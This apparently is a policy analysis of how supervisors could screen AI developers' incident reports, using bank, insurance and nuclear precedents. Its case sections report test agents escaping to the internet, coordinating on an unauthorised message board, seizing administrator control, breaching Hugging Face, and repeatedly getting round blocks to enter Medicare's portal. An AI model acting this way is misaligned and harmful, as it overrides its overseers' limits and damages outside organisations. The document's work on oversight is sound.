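When a test does produce events, the analyst needs a range as well as a percentage. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8.2%, with a 95% interval of about 4.5% to 14.4% using Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples. The result would exceed a supervisor's limit of 5%, but the true rate could still plausibly be 5%. A later result of five in 122 would halve the percentage, and chance could easily explain the drop. With 100 events in 1,220 runs, the interval would narrow to between 6.8% and 9.9%.

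The 8.2% applies to those test runs, not to ordinary use. Testers choose the tasks, tools and safeguards, and these choices can greatly change the result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in the test behind the July breach, adding the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

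The choice of tasks mattered as well. Of the 898 tasks in that test, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a previously solved one. A developer could lower its incident rate by dropping the hardest tasks, so it should report the task set, safeguards and permitted working time along with the rate.

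Both formulas also treat runs as independent. The agents in the July breach passed discoveries to one another, so one agent's success made the next agent's more likely. The usual interval would be too narrow in that situation.

### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during tests of their cyber skills that ran with some safeguards switched off. A technical report by OpenAI traces the trouble back to May:

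| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared software service, which they gradually turn into a message board |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission; around this time an internal team sees both the messages and some of the access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service; a monitoring tool raises an alert about related activity, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
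| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' activity; responders find the compromise and take the service offline |
| 7–8 July | Testing resumes, and agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to investigate, connect its agents to the breach and tell Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

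Hugging Face found the intrusion first, with its own AI-assisted monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) stated that it did not know which model was responsible. A supervisor with both this disclosure and OpenAI's records could have connected the two sooner, but only if those records already contained the earlier escapes.

The case also shows how hard it is to decide what counts as one incident. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services as part of the same episode. One company might file this as a single record and another as five. A supervisor could ask for one record per episode, with a list of the organisations affected.

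A supervisor could have seen a warning sign before anything went wrong by checking what share of agent work was monitored. OpenAI's monitors read its agents' reasoning in many large training runs and most internal coding, but not in these tests. A quarterly figure broken down by type of work could have shown that cyber tests had no such monitoring. A company-wide average would have hidden the gap, since 90 million monitored hours out of 100 million would look reassuring even if all the cyber tests were in the other 10 million.

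OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It also says it used hindsight to improve the monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour, so the estimate may overstate their performance.

A count of near misses could also have triggered a warning if it had been reported often enough. A monthly report for May, due on 15 June, would have arrived 26 days before the break-in and could have included the unauthorised internet access. A quarterly report due 15 days after the end of June would have arrived two days after the break-in ended. Even the monthly report would have depended on the internal team passing on what it saw. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the message board was significant, so the staff who filled in the form might not have known either.

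By 5 July, OpenAI had found an administrator-level compromise of its own systems. That finding called for an event report, which could have given a supervisor up to six days before the break-in on 11 July to ask whether testing should resume. A monthly or quarterly form would not have helped between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the break-in.

Several other indicators could not have given a warning. A count of harm to outsiders would have missed the escapes in May and June, and compute totals would not have distinguished these tests from any others. Data on public products would have left out the internal research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI has since found, by reviewing old records after the breach, that its agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one of the training runs that contributed to that model. No measure of this probing existed when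 it could have been useful, but a developer that tracked it during training could report it in future.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them, and OpenAI accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, to examine only 7 to 13 July, so the evidence on those signals in May and June rests mainly on OpenAI's own account.

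### The Medicare access

An OpenAI agent got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, about three weeks before the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the dates from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

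| Step | Date, in Australian time | Days since the event |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | 0 |
| OpenAI's security team has documented the access | By 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 10 September | 83 |
| Agency staff see the email | 11 September | 84 |
| Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach | Late September | About three months |

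OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information. The agent had read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives a delay one day longer than the table does, apparently because of time zones. The agent entered early on 19 June in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States, and the AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page uses the earlier date. One day is trivial here, but it would matter for a 72-hour deadline, so every time on the form should include its time zone.

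OpenAI discovered this incident in August, through a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. A report for April to June, filed in July, would have omitted it in good faith, and OpenAI would then have had to revise the count. An analyst who sorted incidents by date of discovery would have placed it in the third quarter, although it happened in the second.

An indicator based on the agents' behaviour might have raised an alert in June. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was repeatedly blocked and found ways round the blocks. A developer could count how often its agents keep trying to access a site after being refused. Many cases would be harmless, such as an agent reloading a page that had failed, but a sharp rise would be a reason to check the logs.

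Recording the date a developer notifies an affected organisation would have exposed the later delay. At least 29 days passed between OpenAI's discovery and its email. A list of unresolved incidents on 31 August would have shown that a foreign government agency had gone at least 19 days without being notified. OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That may explain a delay in describing the incident fully, but it is a poor reason for not telling the agency that its server might have a vulnerability.

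The agency also lost time. OpenAI wrote to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day, and nine days passed before the Prime Minister's office and national cyber security officials learned of the incident. A developer's form should therefore record each notice's recipient as well as its date.

On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour, along with six reports that did not include the Medicare case. Tom's Hardware explains that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track". There are sound security reasons for that, but a count of the published reports that day would have missed at least one serious incident the company already knew about.

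Anthropic, Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches. Ranking the four companies by number of disclosures would be a mistake, because a company that searches billions of old runs will find incidents that a less thorough one misses.

### Penalties and near misses

A developer that discovers a near miss may be the only one who knows about it. If reporting it brings a $1 million fine, and concealing it carries a 5% chance of being caught and fined $3 million, the expected cost of concealment is $150,000. The fine for concealment would have to exceed $20 million before reporting became cheaper. Bad publicity and the risk of lawsuits further discourage reporting, and an engineer who fears dismissal may never tell the company about the near miss.

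Punishment therefore distorts the counts. If the company with 70 events and 60% detection reported only half of what it found, it would file 21 reports instead of 42. It could also reduce its exposure to punishment by searching less thoroughly for events, which is worse because its staff would then learn less about their models.

The United States has dealt with this problem in aviation since 1976 through NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which lets pilots, air traffic controllers and others report unsafe events. NASA has no power to punish the people who report, and it removes identifying details before sharing the lessons. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does have that power, but it generally may not use the reports as evidence against the people who file them.

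The FAA also waives fines and licence suspensions for some violations. To qualify, a person must have filed a report within 10 days, broken the rule unintentionally, and had no violation on record in the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still investigate and record it.

Kolt and colleagues suggest that AI developers move towards aviation's reporting norms, and they include near misses among the events that developers should report. Aviation's approach would need changes because there are many pilots but only a handful of frontier developers. Removing a company's name from a report about a huge group of agents would hardly hide its identity, so a supervisor would have to rely on confidentiality and a legal promise not to punish the disclosure. The protection should also extend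 to employees, who often see a problem before the company recognises it.

Voluntary reports cannot show how often events happen either, because nobody knows what share of events people report. Supervisors could instead require developers to include near-miss counts in their routine data, without fining them for high counts, and developers could send detailed accounts through the protected channel.

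Critics can object that such protection would shield negligence. A company could report repeated escapes, fix none, and claim immunity when an agent did damage. The on-call advice at OpenAI on 27 June makes this worry more than hypothetical. Staff knew that agents were using a shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, and the test continued. Even if the company had reported the alert that day, excusing everything that followed would be hard to justify.

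But the law can protect a report without protecting the conduct it describes. A supervisor that learned of the alert could still demand a correction, refuse to let the test continue, or penalise the company for ignoring the demand. As in aviation, the protection could exclude deliberate violations and events that cause harm, and a developer could lose it by leaving a known fault in place. Under these rules, a report on 27 June would have protected OpenAI from a fine over the alert, but not from one over the breach of Hugging Face two weeks later.

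Some carelessness would go unpunished under this arrangement, including carelessness that did no harm only because of luck. That seems acceptable for near misses, because without the protection the supervisor would probably not have heard of them and could not have punished anyone anyway. The argument is weaker where outsiders are likely to discover the event, as Hugging Face did, because the supervisor would then learn of it without offering protection.

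## How bank, insurance and nuclear supervisors screen routine data

American banks, insurers and nuclear plants have filed standard figures for decades, long enough for supervisors to learn how often the figures indicate real trouble. Supervisors in all three industries screen the filings for unusual figures. They publish many of their formulas and limits, and for banks they have published how often the screening was wrong.

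### Banks: predicting the next rating

Each quarter, every insured American bank files a Call Report, a sworn statement containing a balance sheet and an income statement. Examiners visit each bank at least once every 12 months, or every 18 months if it is small, well run and well capitalised. Under the CAMELS system, they rate its capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk from 1 (best) to 5, then give it an overall rating on the same scale. Banks rated 1 or 2 are sound. A bank rated 3 or worse gets more frequent examinations and pays more for deposit insurance.

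A bank can deteriorate between visits, so in the late 1990s the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, built a model called SCOR, short for Statistical CAMELS Off-site Rating. Its purpose is to find banks rated 1 or 2 that are likely to get a 3 or worse next time. Collier, Forbush and colleagues (2003), in *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring*, describe the steps:

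1. The FDIC takes 12 figures from each Call Report and divides them by the bank's total assets. They include equity, pre-tax income, liquid assets, volatile funding, loans 30 to 89 days late, loans at least 90 days late, and "nonaccrual" loans, on which the bank has stopped counting interest as income.
2. It compares the ratings that examiners gave over the past year with the ratios that the same banks had reported a year earlier, and drops any ratio with no consistent relationship to the ratings.
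3. It applies that relationship to the newest Call Reports, which gives each bank a probability of receiving each rating.
4. It adds up the probabilities of a 3, 4 or 5. If the total reaches a set limit, the bank's case manager at the FDIC must review it.

Collier and colleagues give the output for an invented bank. The bank has a 3.2% chance of being rated 1, a 55.0% chance of 2, 36.5% of 3, 4.9% of 4 and 0.4% of 5. Its chance of a downgrade is the sum of the last three, 41.8%, which is above the 35% limit the FDIC used in 2003.

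The case manager also sees which ratios caused the poor score. Low income accounts for about 29% of the gap between the invented bank and a typical bank rated 2, and nonaccrual loans account for 28%. The invented bank's equity is 13.6% of its assets, compared with 9.3% for the typical bank, so a supervisor who checked only a minimum capital ratio would have passed it.

The limit depends partly on how many reviews the staff can do. The FDIC started with 30% in 1999 and raised it to 35% when a weakening economy produced too many flags. By the mid-2010s it was using 50%, which would not have triggered a review of the invented bank.

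### How often SCOR was right

Collier and colleagues tested the model on past data, including years before the FDIC adopted it. They compared its flags with the results of examinations that took place four to six months after each Call Report. Adding up their yearly figures gives two very different periods:

| | 1986–1992 | 1993–2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 51,587 | 74,918 |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 5,045 | 2,117 |
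| Flags | 7,255 | 1,367 |
| Flags followed by a downgrade | 2,858 | 338 |
| Share of downgrades that the model flagged | 57% | 16% |
| Share of flags that were right | 39% | 25% |

From 1993 the model missed 1,779 of 2,117 downgrades, and three out of four flags were false alarms. It flagged only 1.4% of the banks that stayed sound, but downgrades were so rare, at 2.8% of examinations, that these false alarms outnumbered the correct flags. A flagged bank was still about nine times as likely as the average bank to be heading for a downgrade.

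"False alarm" is also a little harsh here, because case managers almost always found noticeable weaknesses at the banks they reviewed, though not enough to justify an early examination or closer supervision.

Collier and colleagues attribute the decline to a change in why examiners downgrade banks. In the recession of the early 1990s, bad loans and poor earnings showed up in the ratios. In good times, examiners are more likely to downgrade a bank for careless lending or weak internal controls, which may not affect the accounts until much later. The model also depends on honest reports. SCOR gave extremely good ratings to BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone, which had substantially misstated their condition before they failed. Examiners uncovered both frauds.

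Another objection is that SCOR predicts examiners' ratings, which may differ from how safe a bank is. If examiners overlook a risk, the model's predictions leave it out too. If they start to take a risk more seriously, the predictions reflect the change only after the new ratings enter the data, about a year later.

The Federal Reserve has used one model that predicts ratings and another that estimates the chance of a bank failing within two years. *Could a CAMELS downgrade model improve off-site surveillance?* notes that many of the banks these models flagged were already in poor condition, so supervisors would have been watching them closely anyway. Correctly flagging such a bank improves a model's measured accuracy but gives supervisors little new information.

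### From a flag to a visit

*Offsite Reviews of 1- and 2-Rated Institutions* (2019), from the FDIC's internal watchdog, its Office of Inspector General (OIG), examines what staff did with the flags over 13 quarters, from the end of 2014 to the end of 2017. By then the FDIC had added a version of SCOR for fast-growing banks and a separate model of rapid growth and unstable funding. Regional offices could add banks for local reasons, as Dallas did with lenders exposed to oil and gas. A supplementary list covered banks with unusual interest-rate or liquidity risk and banks whose assets had grown by more than 15% in one quarter.

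The process is slow. Figures for 31 March are available by 31 May, a supervisor must approve the case manager's review by 15 July, and any extra on-site work must begin by about 15 September. If loans went bad in early January, an examiner might therefore not arrive at the bank until more than eight months later.

Over the period, examiners downgraded 244 banks from a rating of 1 or 2 to a 3 or 4. The three models had flagged 67 of them at some point, and the regional and supplementary lists added 27, for a total of 94 (39%). This test is more generous than the one Collier and colleagues used, because it counted a flag in any quarter of the period.

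The FDIC OIG examined the 150 banks that the programme had missed. Examiners had cited weak management at 72 of them, weak loan administration at 53, declining asset quality at 53 and weak board oversight at 44. Many banks had several of these problems. The Call Report has no line for the quality of board oversight, so a better statistical model of its data would still lack that information. The OIG suggested using software to search successive examination reports for mentions of these problems, which would combine the routine figures with what examiners had already seen.

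The flags took a lot of staff time. The models prompted 1,665 reviews by case managers, but few changed how the FDIC supervised the bank. The evaluation gives the number that did as 47 in one place and 21 in another, so the share was between 1% and 3%. Of the 1,665 reviews, 1,204 were of 128 banks that the models flagged in at least seven of the 13 quarters. Only seven of those 1,204 led to a recommendation for on-site work.

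Case managers and senior managers disagreed about these repeat reviews. Of the 32 case managers FDIC OIG interviewed, 22 said the programme would work better if it left out banks that were flagged repeatedly with no new concern. Senior managers replied that a bank's figures change every quarter and that an outlier deserves a look however often it appears. FDIC OIG sided with the senior managers and recommended training. Their argument is sound for a bank that keeps growing fast, but the numbers do not seem to justify a full review every time. A short check for changes since the last review would have addressed much of both sides' concern.

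Twenty of the 32 case managers reviewed only whatever had triggered the flag, while the other 12 assessed the whole bank. Staff entered the wrong follow-up code in 52 of 112 cases, often recording an already scheduled visit as a result of the programme. These errors made the screening look more useful to senior managers than it was.

### Insurers: counting unusual ratios

American states regulate insurance, and each state receives an annual financial statement from every insurer with a licence there. No state can study all of them as soon as they arrive. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which the states coordinate their work, therefore calculates a standard set of ratios and marks the unusual ones. NAIC's *Insurance Regulatory Information System (IRIS) Ratios Manual* (2024) lists 13 ratios for property and casualty insurers, which cover risks such as fires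 and accidents, and 12 for life and health insurers. The table shows five of the 13:

| Ratio | Usual range | What an unusual value could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Net premiums to surplus | Below 300% | The insurer has taken on too much risk for its financial cushion |
| Change in net premiums over a year | −33% to 33% | It is selling policies fast to raise cash for old claims, or is losing business |
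| Two-year operating ratio | Below 100% | Claims and expenses exceed income from premiums and investments |
| Investment yield | 2.0% to 5.5% | It holds risky assets, or assets that produce little income |
| Change in surplus over a year | −10% to 50% | Its cushion has shrunk, or has grown suspiciously fast |

Surplus is what an insurer would have left after paying everything it owed. "Net" premiums exclude the share the insurer passes to reinsurers, which are companies that insure insurers.

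Suppose an insurer has $60 million of surplus and $165 million of net premiums, a premium-to-surplus ratio of 275%. A fall in the stock market then cuts its surplus by 17%, to $50 million, which raises the ratio to 330%. The insurer has two unusual results, the higher ratio and the drop in surplus, although it sells the same policies as before.

An analyst therefore can't treat every unusual value as a warning. If a healthy insurer had a 10% chance of an unusual value on each of the 13 ratios, and the ratios were independent, it would have a 75% chance of at least one unusual value. It would have only a 3% chance of four or more, so it makes sense to count the unusual values before deciding how worried to be. But the ratios are not independent. Seven of them compare something with surplus, so a bad year in the stock market can push several out of range together. The NAIC manual says that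 stable insurers sometimes have several unusual results, and it leaves the depth of the follow-up to analysts who know the insurer.

An insurer that passes policies to a reinsurer receives a commission, which can raise its surplus and improve its other ratios enough to hide a problem. Analysts therefore need to look closely at the ratio of this "surplus aid" to surplus, whatever the other ratios show. If it exceeds 15%, the manual's instructions are to recalculate several ratios without the aid. With surplus aid of 20%, a premium ratio of 270% becomes 270 ÷ 0.8 = 338%, which is no longer in the usual range.

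The NAIC calls its ratios "reasonably effective" in telling troubled insurers from stable ones, a vaguer claim than the FDIC's published counts of hits and misses. It warns states against relying on the ratios alone or basing licensing decisions on them without further analysis. The usual ranges come from the recent experience of insurers that became insolvent and may not suit different economic conditions, so staff review the ratios every year.

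### Reactors: four colours

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) started its Reactor Oversight Process in 2000, according to a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. NRC's *ROP Framework* explains that each plant's operator submits a set of performance indicators every quarter. The NRC gives each indicator a colour and publishes most of them, but keeps those on security confidential. Its inspectors, some of whom work permanently at the plants, check the figures for accuracy and examine what the indicators don't cover.

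One indicator counts scrams, which are rapid shutdowns of a reactor. NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, last updated in December 2024, defines it in effect as:

scram rate = unplanned scrams in the last four quarters ÷ critical hours in those quarters × 7,000

A reactor is "critical" when its nuclear chain reaction sustains itself, and 7,000 hours is typical for a year of operation. The NRC combines the colours with the results of its own inspections. For a plant with no other problems, they work roughly as follows:

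| Colour | Scrams per 7,000 hours | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 3 | Normal performance | The standard inspections that every plant receives |
| White | Above 3 | Outside the normal range, but still meeting safety objectives | An extra inspection of the cause and of the operator's remedy |
| Yellow | Above 6 | A minimal reduction in the safety margin | A broader inspection, which also asks whether the same weakness exists elsewhere in the plant |
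| Red | Above 25 | A significant reduction in the safety margin | A team inspection of the whole plant, with senior NRC managers involved |

At the worst level of performance, the NRC can suspend the operating licence.

A plant with three scrams in 7,000 hours has a rate of exactly 3 and stays green, but if it had run for only 6,000 hours, the rate would be 3.5, which is white. Something similar happened at the Callaway plant in Missouri, which had three scrams in the last nine months of 2020 and fewer operating hours than usual. GlobalSpec, a trade publication, reports that the NRC moved it up to the second of its five levels of oversight.

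According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, the NRC set the limit between green and white so that 95% of reactors would be green, based on past performance. It based the higher limits largely on risk. A white reading therefore indicates that a plant is unusual, while a yellow or red one is meant to show that it has become less safe.

The NRC counts manual scrams (rapid reactor shutdowns) as well as automatic ones, which could make an operator hesitate to shut down a reactor that is behaving oddly. It reduces that pressure by responding to poor indicators with inspections and generally reserving fines for conduct such as deliberately misreporting information or punishing workers who raise safety concerns.

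### Davis-Besse: a leak that the indicator did not count

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found, by chance, a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. Cooling water had leaked through cracks, and the boric acid in it had eaten away the steel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* puts the hole's area at 20 to 30 square inches. It went through all 6.63 inches of the lid's carbon steel, down to a thin stainless steel lining that was never designed to hold the pressure. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) describes the incident as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

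A supervisor can miss a danger because nobody measures it, because the measurement does not stand out as a warning, or because nobody acts on the warning in time. All three failures occurred at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant.

The indicators had been in use for about two years. One of them covered leaks of cooling water, but NRC counts only "identified" leakage, meaning water that the operator has traced to a source. The indicator turns white when the worst reading in a month exceeds half the limit in the plant's licence. Nobody had traced the leak in the lid, so the indicator could have been green while the acid ate through the steel. The other published indicators cover matters such as scrams, backup power, emergency drills and radiation doses, and none measures corrosion of the vessel.

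In 1993 the industry concluded that undetected leaks were unlikely to cause extensive corrosion, because someone would notice a leaking nozzle first. The NRC agreed, according to its brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*. Anyone who held this view had little reason to design an indicator for corrosion.

GAO found that NRC inspectors knew of signs of leaking and corrosion at the plant but did not recognise their importance. An automatic limit would not have helped, because the signs were observations, not numbers in a filing. NRC (2004) complained that GAO's draft report did not give a balanced account of the agency's actions.

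The NRC failed to act in the last months. After cracked nozzles turned up at other plants of the same design, NRC staff prepared an order for Davis-Besse to shut down for an inspection by 31 December 2001. The owner, FirstEnergy, resisted, and the NRC shelved the order and let the plant run until 16 February 2002. These details come from NIRS, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, but GAO confirms that the NRC allowed the delay. The reactor ran at full pressure for those extra 47 days behind a lining that could have burst, though the hole must have been growing for much longer.

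### Silicon Valley Bank: warnings without action

Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had most of the information they needed before the bank failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, published a review of its own conduct the following month.

The bank's parent company grew from $71 billion of assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, an average of almost 15% a quarter. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. By the end of 2022 it had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it intended to hold to maturity, against about $16 billion of equity. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its equity but required it to disclose them. A screen based on reported equity would therefore have shown a healthy bank, even though the losses were public. None of the 12 ratios in SCOR, as Collier and colleagues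 described it, would have captured them.

The examiners had noticed other problems well before that. In late 2021 they issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity. In May 2022 they issued three more, on its board, risk management and internal audit, and that summer they lowered its rating for management. In November they criticised how it managed interest-rate risk, although the bank had been breaching its own limits for that risk on and off since 2017. When it failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times the average for similar banks.

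The review gives several reasons why the Federal Reserve acted late. As the bank grew, responsibility for it passed to a different team, which supervised larger banks under stricter standards, and the change took time. Supervisors did not fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become, and they kept rating its liquidity as satisfactory after finding basic weaknesses in how it managed that risk. They tended to gather more evidence before escalating. Staff told the reviewers that a policy change had pressured them to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. In 2022 supervisors began work on an informal agreement that would have required the bank to fix its problems, but the bank collapsed before they delivered it.

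Michael Barr, who led the review, became the Federal Reserve's head of supervision only in July 2022, so it was convenient for him to blame his predecessors' policies. But the dates and number of findings come from supervisory records, and they show a long gap between warning and action, whoever was responsible. The older shortcomings that Tarullo describes also suggest that the policy change was not the only cause.

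Customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. A quarterly report could have shown that the bank was exposed to a run, but this run happened too fast for routine data to detect. Once it started, only a remedy already in place would have helped, so the months that supervisors had spent on findings and drafts did the most damage.

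### What makes screening possible

All three systems depend on companies using the same definitions. "90 days late" means the same thing for a loan in every Call Report, and the NAIC manual gives the page and line of the annual statement for each number in its ratios. Even so, about a quarter of the downgraded banks that the FDIC's programme missed had filed corrections to their Call Reports.

The systems also need many comparable companies or a long record of operation. SCOR's tests used between 3,878 and 9,911 examinations a year. When the FDIC left out credit card banks in one trial and large banks in another, the forecasts got worse, because the model relies on differences between banks. There are far fewer reactors than banks, but each runs for thousands of hours a year, and the NRC had about four decades of experience to draw on when it designed its indicators.

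Supervisors also need to know what trouble looks like before they set a limit. The NAIC uses insurers that became insolvent. Bank failures are rare in good years, so the FDIC's SCOR uses rating downgrades, of which there were 153 even in 1995, the full year with the fewest. Those ratings all came from examiners who had inspected the banks on site. The FDIC could build its screen only because the examinations came first. This order matters for frontier AI because no supervisor has yet rated a developer.

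## Screening AI developers' reports and deciding whom to examine

Even without past ratings to predict, a supervisor of AI developers could screen filings with simple arithmetic, as long as it chose its indicators and limits before the filings arrived. Each quarter's work would have seven steps:

1. Check that the filing is complete. A blank field or a changed definition counts as an exception, since otherwise a company with a bad figure would gain by leaving it out.
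2. Convert counts to rates, such as incidents per million agent-hours.
3. Compare each rate with a fixed limit.
4. Compare it with the developer's own earlier filings.
5. Compare it with the other developers' filings.
6. Combine the results, using pairs of indicators that the supervisor has chosen in advance.
7. Send exceptions to an analyst, record what the analyst finds, and use those records to revise the limits once a year.

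### One filing, step by step

Company A, an invented developer, has eight earlier filings on record. It listed 11 internal deployments last quarter and 10 this quarter. The filing passes the completeness check because the company explains in a note that it retired the other deployment. The table shows six indicators. The "own record" column gives the company's average over the eight earlier quarters, with the standard deviation, a measure of how far a figure usually strays from its average, in brackets.

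| Indicator | Reported figures | Value | Limit | Own record | Other four developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours with no reported use | 22 million of 216 million | 10% | Above 15% | 8% (2) | 5% to 14% |
| Autonomous share of research compute | 37 million of 120 million chip-hours | 31% | Above 40% | 24% (4) | 15% to 38% |
| Autonomous outputs that a human reviewed | 148,000 of 400,000 | 37% | Below 25% | 44% (4) | 30% to 60% |
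| Growth in the number of people who can use a version with fewer safeguards | From 3,500 to 4,200 | 20% | Above 50% | 12% (10) | 0% to 45% |
| Unauthorised agent actions per million agent-hours | 84 in 12 million | 7 | Above 10 | 6 (1.5) | 2 to 8 |
| Median days from an event to its discovery | 12 | 12 | Above 30 | 14 (5) | 6 to 25 |

All six values are within their limits and within the range of the other developers. Each is also less than two standard deviations from the company's own average, a common cutoff because only about 5% of values fall further away when they vary randomly along a bell curve. Based on these three tests, the filing would not prompt further review.

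But the supervisor had decided in advance to read two of the indicators together. The autonomous share of research compute is seven points above its average, or 1.75 standard deviations. The review rate is seven points below its average, which is also 1.75. To combine them, the analyst adds the two moves in the worrying direction and divides by √2, which keeps the total on the same scale if the two figures vary independently:

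combined score = (1.75 + 1.75) ÷ √2 ≈ 2.5

That is above 2, so the filing goes to an analyst. It warrants a closer look because many more outputs are going unchecked. Last quarter the company's agents produced 300,000 outputs and staff reviewed 132,000, leaving 168,000 unchecked. This quarter staff reviewed 12% more, but the number left unchecked rose by half, to 252,000.

Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. They argue that their metrics are most useful in combination, because no single one tracks automation or its effects perfectly. For example, they would worry if a company used AI more in high-stakes decisions while the defects in its AI-generated work increased. But a rise in reported incidents is less alarming if the company's detection rate in staged tests has also risen.

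The combined score has two weaknesses. First, if Company A's autonomous share and review rate had always moved together, the review rate would add no information and the correct score would be 1.75 rather than 2.5. Second, the supervisor must choose which pairs to combine before seeing the data. Six indicators make 15 pairs and 30 make 435, so an analyst who searched them all would nearly always find something odd.

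### Five companies are too few for an ordinary peer test

About five companies would fall in the top tier of the FRONTIER bill. That is too few to use the natural rule of flagging any company more than two standard deviations from the group's average, because no company in a group of five can be that far from it.

The reason is that an extreme value pulls the average towards itself and inflates the standard deviation. For a group of n companies, the furthest that any one of them can lie from the average, in sample standard deviations, is:

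(n − 1) ÷ √n

With five developers, none can be more than 4 ÷ 2.24, or 1.79, standard deviations from the average. Suppose four developers report 4 unauthorised actions per million agent-hours and the fifth reports 100. The average is 23.2 and the standard deviation is 42.9, so the fifth developer is 1.79 standard deviations above the average. It would still be 1.79 above if it had reported 10,000. A two-deviation rule therefore needs at least six developers before it can flag anyone, and a three-deviation rule needs 11.

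A better test compares each company with only the other four. If those four report 3, 4, 4 and 5, their average is 4 and their standard deviation is about 0.8, so a rate of 100 stands out clearly. But four values give a poor idea of the normal range. Even if all five companies were alike and their figures followed a bell curve, each would have about a 17% chance of falling more than two standard deviations from the average of the other four. Each indicator would therefore flag nearly one harmless company per quarter on average. To reduce this chance to 5% for each company, the supervisor would have to raise the limit to about 3.6 standard deviations.

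Neither version would detect a decline across all five companies. If competition drove every developer's review rate down from 45% to 30%, each would still look normal beside the others. Peer figures are therefore more useful as background for the analyst than as a trigger.

### Many indicators and few troubled filings

Each added indicator could reveal something that the others miss, but it also adds false alarms, as the insurers' ratios do. If a harmless filing had an independent 5% chance of setting off each of 30 indicators, the screen would flag 1 − 0.95^30, or 79%, of harmless filings. It would flag 26% with six indicators and 51% with the 14 metrics that Chan and colleagues propose. Real indicators overlap, which would usually lower these figures, but a form with 30 indicators would still flag too many harmless filings.

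The supervisor could flag fewer harmless filings by moving each limit further from the average, but it would then miss more real problems. To flag only 5% of harmless filings with 30 indicators, it would have to move each limit from about two standard deviations to about 3.1. A problem that pushed one indicator up by three standard deviations would cross the limit about 85% of the time at two standard deviations, but only about 44% of the time at 3.1.

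Even a good screen produces many false alarms when trouble is rare. Five companies that file every quarter send 20 filings a year. Suppose 10% of the filings come from a company with a serious problem, and the screen flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Harmless | 1.8 | 16.2 | 18 |
| Total | 3.4 | 16.6 | 20 |

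On average, 1.6 of 3.4 flags would be correct, or 47%, compared with 39% at best for the FDIC's SCOR model. The screen would be well worth having, because a flag would raise the estimated chance of trouble at a company from 10% to 47%, and a clean result would lower it to about 2%. But slightly more than half of the flagged companies would still be harmless.

Nobody knows whether an AI screen could detect 80% of troubled filings, and it would take a long time to find out. Five years of filings would include about ten troubled ones. If the screen had flagged eight of those, the 95% interval for its true detection rate would run from 49% to 94%. The supervisor could calculate that interval only if it had learned of the two filings the screen missed.

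### Choosing among the remedies

| Remedy | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | They work with one company or five, and catch a slow decline | The first limits are guesses, and a company can stay just inside them |
| Own-history tests | They avoid differences between companies' definitions | They miss a steady climb |
| Fewer indicators | Six produce about a third as many flagged harmless filings as 30 | The supervisor may drop the one that mattered |
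| Random examinations | They can find problems that no indicator covers | They rarely hit the troubled company at the right time |

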